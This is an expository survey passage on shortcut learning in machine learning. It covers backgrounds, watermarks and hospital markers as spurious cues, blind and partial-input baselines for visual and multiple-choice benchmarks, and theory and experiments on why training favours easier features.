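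They also report that they could fool a network on 87.5% of the objects by choosing the background. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts if any one of the many available backgrounds changes the network's answer to that background's class. More accurate networks generally got more information from backgrounds but were also misled less by unsuitable ones. All of these failures occurred with composite pictures, so they show what information the networks used, but not how often the networks would fail on real photographs.

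In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested image recognition on real photographs from new places. In their opening example, a commercial service identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. Three pictures are weak evidence, so they then used photographs from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view.

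"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites. It tested the network on pictures taken at those ten sites on other days, and on pictures from nine new sites with broadly the same mix of species.

| What the network received | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
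| Only the part containing the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error roughly doubled at new sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error at both kinds of site, but it was still more than twice as high at new sites. So the background can't be the whole explanation. The lighting, camera type and angle also change from site to site, and cropped pictures still contain some background.

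These failures occur in actual use, or very close to it, because biologists want to train a program once and then use it with cameras in new places. Earlier tests mostly concealed the problem because, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most proposed systems had used the same camera locations for training and testing. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the pictures that Beery and colleagues collected, pairing them with pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across regions.

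### The source tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is an older benchmark of 9,963 photographs from Flickr. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source, a cue that was not part of the scene. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the tag as a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe how they exposed it with a method that traces a classifier's score back to the pixels. The method gives each pixel p a relevance Rₚ, so that the relevances add up to the score f(x) for the picture x:

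Σ Rₚ = f(x)

They compared two classifiers that both recognised horses very well. One was a neural network, whose most relevant pixels were on the horse and rider. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small local features of a picture. For some pictures, its most relevant pixels were on the tag in the lower left corner.

Such a map is only a clue to what a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from car to horse. Pfungst had tested Clever Hans in the same way, by giving the signals on purpose.

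The neural network had a different shortcut. It needed square pictures, so software padded the borders of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the maps by hand, but found it after a program sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns.

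The tag can explain only part of the Fisher-vector classifier's success, since about four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. In some of those, the classifier used the horse and rider, or the wooden hurdles at riding events. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that classifiers of this kind will certainly fail in the real world, where horses have no copyright signs. The prediction is reasonable, but the failures were demonstrated on edited pictures in the laboratory.

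### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Source marks have caused errors on unedited medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Recognising the hospital would therefore give a network a lot of information about the likely diagnosis.

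In a medical version of Name That Dataset, a network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. One possible clue is the metal marker that staff place beside the patient to show left and right, which can look different between hospitals.

Zech and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well networks detected pneumonia. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. On the combined test set from the first two, ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

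A network's score could also drop at a new hospital because the patients or the labelling differ. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common in both hospital systems or ten times as common in one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. With unequal rates, its score on its own test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates made the network more likely to use the hospital as a cue.

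During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so the source almost completely determined the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. Their AUC was about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections but fell below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. When the researchers examined which parts of the X-rays mattered, they found the networks used text markers and other features outside the lungs, as well as some within them.

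These results are much closer to failures in practice than the horse pictures are, because the X-rays were real and a hospital could have bought such a program because of its original score. But testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some misleading cues are common to many hospitals, so a network that relies on them can do well at a new one. For example, if staff everywhere tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, signs of that machine will help predict disease at the new hospital too.

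## Visual and multiple-choice questions answered from part of the input

In visual question answering, a program gets a picture and must answer a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" The partial-input baseline for this task removes the picture. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also remove the question and keep only the answer options. They have applied these two controls to new benchmarks for over a decade, and models have often scored well without the input that the benchmarks' makers thought essential.

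### A question-only baseline from the start

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They told workers to imagine a smart robot that could recognise the objects in a picture, and to write a question that would stump it but that any person looking at the picture could easily answer. The instructions also said that the question must require the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words, and a program's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it:

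accuracy = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Unlike the makers of SNLI, Agrawal and colleagues published a partial-input baseline along with the dataset. The table shows scores in percent. (The people and the models answered different portions of the test data.)

| | All questions | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Model, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
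| Model, question and picture | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People, question and picture | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

The picture added about 42 points to people's score but only 7 to the model's, and only 2 to the model's on yes-or-no and number questions. The model had learned from hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers, and could score 50% from the question alone. Agrawal and colleagues took people's low score without the picture as a sign that visual information was critical to the task, but that score shows only that it was critical for people. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports a similar pattern for DAQUAR, an older and smaller dataset. A model scored 17.2% without the pictures and 19.4% with them, while people scored 7.9% without them.

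### Why the answers were skewed

Some of the answers were predictable because of how the world is. Most bananas are yellow, for example. Others were predictable because the workers could see the picture while they wrote. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that doesn't have one, so the answer to such a question is nearly always "yes". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, give these figures:

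| Question begins with | Answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | yes | 98% |
| "Do you see a" | yes | 87% |
| "Is the man standing" | no | 69% |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 41% |
| "How many" | 2 | 39% |

Workers were told to ask only questions that required the picture, but that instruction could not prevent this. A worker who asks about a clock tower has followed the instruction, because nobody can be sure of the answer without looking. As with the contradictions in SNLI, the pattern appears only across many questions.

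Making "yes" and "no" equally common in the whole dataset would not have solved the problem either, because a model could still learn which answer goes with which opening words. The same question needed different answers for different pictures. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes, which workers could edit until the answer changed. Since workers could not edit photographs in this way, Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photograph:

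1. Software found the 24 photographs most similar to the original, using features computed by VGGNet, an image-recognition network.
2. A worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for example, needs a picture with a woman in it.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph.

Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs.

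A question-only model scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the original dataset and 43.0% on the new one. The best model that was also given the pictures scored 60.4% and 59.1%, so its lead grew from 12 points to 16. The question-only score stayed fairly high because many questions had no second picture, and a model that ignores the pictures can still answer correctly for one of each pair. The scoring rule also gives full marks for both "yes" and "no" if at least three workers gave each answer.

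The pairs also tested more directly whether a model used the picture. One model trained on the original dataset gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the new dataset, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. A model that ignored the pictures would have given the same answer every time, so this one did use them to some extent. Some of its failures may have come from difficulty telling the two pictures apart rather than from relying on the question. The model received its pictures as VGGNet features, and the software had chosen each second picture because its VGGNet features were close to those of the first.

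### Exam questions that did not need their pictures

The models of 2015 had to learn the answers from the dataset. Later multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, are built on a large language model that can already answer many questions from its training on text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested how well models could answer questions from six benchmarks without the pictures. Some questions, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", needed only general knowledge. Others contained their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, at least six of eight language models answered correctly without a picture. On MMMU, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without pictures, compared with 22.1% for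 guessing.

The same paper also tried to measure how many test questions had leaked into the training data. It compared three scores: the multimodal model's score with pictures (Sᵥ), its score without them (S₀), and the score of the language model it was built from (Sₜ).

multimodal gain = Sᵥ − S₀

multimodal leakage = max(0, S₀ − Sₜ)

On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with the pictures and 43.6% without them, while its original language model scored 25.7%. The pictures therefore added only 1.2 points, and the "leakage" was 17.9 points. That leakage figure is almost certainly too high. When the original language model saw two worked examples first, it refused less often and used the right answer format, and its score rose to 35.1%, which accounts for more than half of the 17.9 points. Training with pictures may also have taught Sphinx some facts, or how to answer exam questions, without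 including any test questions.

To make a better benchmark, MMStar, the researchers discarded questions that more than two of the eight language models could answer without the picture, then chose 1,500 of the rest by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% on MMStar without pictures, well below the 24.6% expected from guessing. Models sometimes refuse to answer when there is no picture, and the selection had removed many questions that GPT-4 Turbo got right. A low score without pictures can therefore come from refusals or from how the questions were selected.

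### Training on the test set

A blind score measures only what a model can answer already, and a model might learn more of a benchmark's patterns later. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for these patterns before they release a benchmark. Their method has five steps:

1. Remove the pictures or videos, but keep the questions, options and right answers.
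2. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a small language model on four of the parts, then have it answer the questions in the fifth.
4. Do this five times, holding out a different part each time.
5. Compare the average score with that of the same model before training.

The model never trains on the question it has to answer, so it can't improve just by memorising that question's answer. It has to learn patterns that the questions share. The comparison in step 5 separates these patterns from what the model already knew. The table shows the scores for Qwen2-7B, the language model that Brown and colleagues used. (They calculated the gains before rounding.)

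| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains consist mainly of questions made from templates. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the contents and layout of rooms shown on video, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books were the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, while a bookcase was the correct answer in none of the 42 that included one.

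On MMMU, the training made almost no difference, but GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without pictures, probably by relying mostly on general knowledge. A blind test can also miss patterns that a model could learn with training. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

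One could object that an honest competitor never trains on the test answers, so these patterns would do no harm. But training data made from the same templates contains the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores might have concluded that the model had become much better at understanding space. (After hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions, the trained model scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without them.)

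The method gives only a lower limit, because a stronger model might find more patterns. Like other partial-input baselines, it also can't find cues that involve the missing input. The exact gains are uncertain too, ranging from about 13 to 18 points in repeated runs on CV-Bench.

### Leading models without the pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025 without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracies for three of the models. The blind scores, meaning those without pictures, were calculated from the numbers of correct answers.

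| Benchmark | Pictures | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Removed | 43.8 | 44.9 | 32.1 |
| | Included | 61.5 | 63.5 | 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Removed | 43.9 | 49.2 | 37.9 |
| | Included | 65.5 | 65.9 | 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (30 subjects) | Removed | 47.9 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| | Included | 76.0 | 68.0 | 81.0 |

MMMU-Pro is a revised version of MMMU that leaves out questions language models could answer without pictures. These newer models still got nearly half of it right without pictures. But Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with pictures on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so better guessing from the text can't explain its lead.

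The 70% to 80% figure is also less striking than it sounds, because it isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with the pictures and 50% by guessing at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

The models often described pictures they had not received. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it had a picture, though it may just become more cautious when told that it has none. Either way, the wording of a blind test can affect the score. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tells models that no image is available, whereas *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, removes the image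 and leaves the prompt unchanged, so their blind scores may not be comparable.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, this model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model they started from was a year older than the benchmark, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the result. The trained model had evidently learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

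### Choosing an answer without the question

On a multiple-choice test, the options are another source of cues. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) reports competitive results on Visual7W for a model that received only the text. Visual7W is a set of picture questions with four options each, and people wrote the incorrect options for each question. On VQA, the question-only model of Agrawal and colleagues scored 55.9% when it could choose from 18 options and 50.4% when it had to answer freely, so most of its score did not depend on having options.

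In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options from three text benchmarks without the questions. Each prompt included 5 to 25 worked examples in the same options-only format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these results.

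The models might have memorised leaked test questions. To check this, Balepur and colleagues gave them each question with the right answer repeated under all four letters, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do better than chance. The models scored close to the baseline, which makes exact memorisation unlikely. However, this test would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the right answer without its letter.

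To test whether the options contained artifacts, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted two options and one was right, it earned half a point, the average score from guessing between them. On ARC, a set of science questions, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have got some information by comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time. People had written HellaSwag's right continuations and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

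Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested one such cue by editing it. They worked with six sets of medical picture questions, on which a group of models averaged 62.6% with everything, 54.0% without the picture and 29.7% with only the options. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they edited wrong options to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often, so the questions had not simply become more confusing in general. (A more specific wrong answer may also be more believable, apart from its length.)

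Finally, a model might work out the missing question. If the options are Mars, Venus, Jupiter and the Moon, the question is probably which one is not a planet or which one orbits the Earth, and the answer to both is the Moon. Balepur and colleagues had models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. The models were usually about as accurate this way as when they answered from the options alone. In a sample of 50 correct answers that Llama 2 gave this way on ARC, 43 of its questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. Working out the question explains some of the options-only score, but not most of it.

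Inferring a missing question from the answer choices is a form of reasoning, and whether it makes a test invalid depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that reconstructs a science question this way still needs to know the science to answer it correctly. But on a vision test, a model that infers from the text what the picture probably shows isn't using the ability being tested.

### What a blind score of 45% implies

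Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 80 right with the pictures and 45 right without them. Guessing would give about 25 right answers and rarely more than 34, so the text must have helped. If the model knew the answers to a share k of the questions from the text and guessed evenly on the rest, then:

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.45

This gives k ≈ 0.27, so about 27 of the 45 correct answers came from the text and 18 from luck. The same calculation for the score of 80 gives about 73 answers that the model knew. On this assumption, the pictures accounted for about 47 known answers, more than the 35 obtained by subtracting one score from the other. The assumption may be wrong, because a model can often rule out one or two options before it guesses.

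There are also limits that don't depend on how the model guesses. Between 35 and 55 questions must have gone from wrong to right when the model had the picture. The number is 35 if it kept all 45 of its earlier correct answers, and 55 if the pictures misled it on 20 of them. The researcher can find the exact number by comparing the answers question by question. (If the model's answers vary from run to run, some of these changes will be random.)

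As with the hypothesis-only scores on SNLI, the blind score doesn't show that the model ignored the picture when it had one. The two scores also don't show that it used the picture properly on the other questions, because it might have relied on a background or a hospital marker. It could have answered anywhere from 0 to 80 questions from the intended visual evidence.

### Swapping the picture

Replacing the picture with one that calls for a different answer can narrow this range. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as a disease sign. They replaced the X-ray with another patient's for which the correct answer was the opposite or, as a control, the same. The table shows the percentage of each model's originally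 correct answers that changed.

| Model | New X-ray, opposite answer | New X-ray, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three models used the X-rays, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Gemma refused to answer any of these questions without an X-ray, so removing the picture alone would have made it seem completely dependent on the image. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both versions, so the X-ray affected its answers but did little to help it determine whether the finding was present.

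## Why training settles on the easier cue

In many of the datasets described so far, a model could have used the intended cue and still scored well. The network in the star-and-moon problem could have used shape, but it learned position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ordinary training favours any feature that separates the labels in the dataset, whether or not people would define the object by it. Which feature a network uses depends partly on the feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, and also on its availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it.

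Availability depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, although rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint. (The only source for the story is a personal communication.)

### Two perfect cues of different sizes

Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1, and each example has two features, x₁ = 5y and x₂ = y. Either feature gives the label perfectly, but the first is five times as large. The model computes a score and turns it into p, the probability it assigns to the right label:

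s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ys))

Training starts with both weights at zero. With a step size of η, each step changes each weight by:

Δwⱼ = η · (1 − p) · y · xⱼ

In every example, y · x₁ is 5 and y · x₂ is 1, so each step changes the first weight five times as much as the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights after one step are 0.25 and 0.05. The first feature then contributes 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to the score of a positive example, and the second contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. However long training lasts, the first weight remains five times the second, and the first feature contributes 25 times as much to the score.

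On a test example where the features conflict, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −1, the score is 1.25 − 0.05 = 1.20. The model therefore follows the larger feature, and more training only increases its confidence.

The larger feature also slows learning of the smaller one. The factor (1 − p) shrinks as the model's answers improve, and after one step p is already 0.79. If the smaller feature were the only one, p would still be about 0.51, and the next change to its weight would be more than twice as large.

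The labels give no reason to favour either feature. Dividing the first by five would make the two weights equal.

### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied a feature's reliability and availability independently. They generated examples from two hidden features, a "core" one that indicated the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was at most as reliable. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. Since both features were noisy, even an ideal classifier would have used both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal one did.

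When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

Linear models showed little bias, which seems to contradict the logistic regression result above. This is probably because the features in this experiment were noisy, so no pair of weights could label every example correctly. The loss then has a single best solution, and enough training reaches it regardless of the size of the features. With two perfect features, infinitely many pairs of weights label every example correctly, so which one the model learns depends on the path training takes.

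Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for a wide network with one hidden layer. The network's output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aᵢμᵢ, where aᵢ is the feature's size and μᵢ is its average distance from zero in standard deviations, which determines how predictive it is. A 90% reliable feature has a μ of about 1.28 and an 85% reliable one has a μ of about 1.04, so the output would be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature was about 1.24 times as large. The rule shows which feature the network favors but not by how much, and the bias could be tiny near that threshold. In their experiments with an 85% reliable shortcut, they made the shortcut 64 times as large.

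Similar effects appear in pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background. This may help explain why backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does, are common shortcuts.

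A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose when the correlation rose.

### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be more available because the rule for using it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If all positive examples have high values of a feature and all negative ones low values, one cut separates them. In the paper's more complex features, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six cuts.

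They trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 more complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. They then shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the test examples to break its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features made no difference because the networks had ignored them.

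The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature, and scored about 95% on new examples from the same source. When the simple feature was absent, the same kinds of network scored 100%. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, the easier cue lowered the score even on an i.i.d. test.

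These results come from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers use such data because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" for natural data. Models trained on real benchmarks have relied less exclusively on the easier cue. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI, for example, used the premise as well as the cues in the hypothesis.

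### Exceptions to the shortcut

Most real shortcuts fail on a few training examples, but these exceptions may not teach a model the intended rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show why in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They gave a linear model one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of the training examples, and 298 features of random noise.

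The model labelled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. But it scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, although the reliable feature alone would have given 100%. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and had in effect memorised the hundred or so exceptions by using the random noise.

Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of gradient descent. When a linear model can label every training example correctly, long training moves it towards the smallest weights that give each example a margin of at least 1:

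minimise Σ wⱼ², subject to yᵢ · s(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1, while the reliable feature would need a weight of 1 to give the same margin. Even after adding the extra weights on the noise, the total weight can be smaller than in a model that relies mainly on the reliable feature. Puli and colleagues prove this for cases where the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise features.

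Exceptions would have had a different effect without the noise. Suppose the larger feature in the earlier two-feature example has the wrong sign in one of every hundred examples. Putting weight on it now pushes the model toward the wrong answer on those examples, and the smallest weights that satisfy every example are 0 for the larger feature and 1 for the smaller. Training approaches this solution slowly, because the 99 ordinary examples at first increase the weight on the larger feature. Whether exceptions teach the intended rule therefore depends on how long training lasts and whether the model has an easier way to fit them.

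### One hundred copies of BERT

If several rules fit the training data about equally well, chance differences in training can determine which one a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained language model, and the copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

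They then tested each copy on MultiNLI's development set and on HANS, where a model that relies on word overlap misclassifies the non-entailed pairs. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS overlap, entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
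| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS subsequence, not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS constituent, not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MultiNLI, any two of the copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", some copies were always wrong and others were right about two thirds of the time. Each of these sentence types has 1,000 test pairs, so random variation in which pairs were chosen could account for only a few percentage points of the difference.

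A researcher who trained BERT only once could therefore have concluded either that it ignores word order or that it often uses it. However, no copy got more than 4% of the passives right, or more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. The training data and the pretrained model prevented good performance on these examples, and chance mattered mainly for the other kinds of overlap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many points with about the same loss, and that small differences determine which one it reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate regions of low loss.

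In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible score. For example, a model that classifies skin lesions may need to use the ink marks that doctors sometimes draw around lesions they think are cancerous, because the marks can carry information that the picture of the lesion lacks. In an underspecified case, a model that uses the intended rule could score as well as one that uses the shortcut, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

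They repeated the HANS experiment with a larger BERT, using five separately pretrained copies and fine-tuning each 20 times. Scores on HANS again varied, and were almost uncorrelated with scores on MultiNLI (0.07), so choosing the model with the best MultiNLI score would not have helped find one that did well on HANS. The random start of pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had held constant, also affected the HANS scores.

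The same happened with images. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was much smaller on some other tests, including 0.2 points on one with household objects in unusual positions.

Training runs can differ in test error without differing much in overall accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT on a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on all possible examples of the same kind. Most of the apparent difference between good and bad runs came from which examples were in the test set.

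### What changes the outcome

For images, a network's architecture has had less effect than its training data on which cue it uses. In earlier work on texture by Hermann and colleagues, four kinds of network trained on ImageNet in the usual way had shape biases between 11.2% and 28.2%, so all four relied mainly on texture. Changing the training pictures had made ResNet-50 rely mostly on shape. These changes may have altered how predictive each cue was, since distorting the colours makes surface appearance a less reliable guide to the label, and cropping smaller pieces from the pictures makes shape less reliable.

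For language, pretraining and scale have helped. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained five models on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 50% on HANS.

| Model | Text used in pretraining | MultiNLI | HANS |
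|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Longer training on MultiNLI also helped. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. McCoy and colleagues had stopped after three, the usual number, so some of their copies of BERT might have done better on HANS with more training.

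Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models improve by learning from rare exceptions. They counted 727 pairs among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs that are not entailed even though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, while the HANS paper had counted 261. To test the idea, they removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had almost no effect. Pretraining had made a few exceptions much more useful, but had not itself taught the models to reject the overlap rule.

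Exceptions don't always help this much. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, only 247 pairs have the same words but different meanings. On a test of such pairs, the largest pretrained model scored 39.5%, slightly less than BERT-base without any pretraining (40.6%). The sentences in these pairs are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. Even when Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 such pairs, the models struggled to reach 90%, while a similar number of HANS pairs quickly brought them to 100%.

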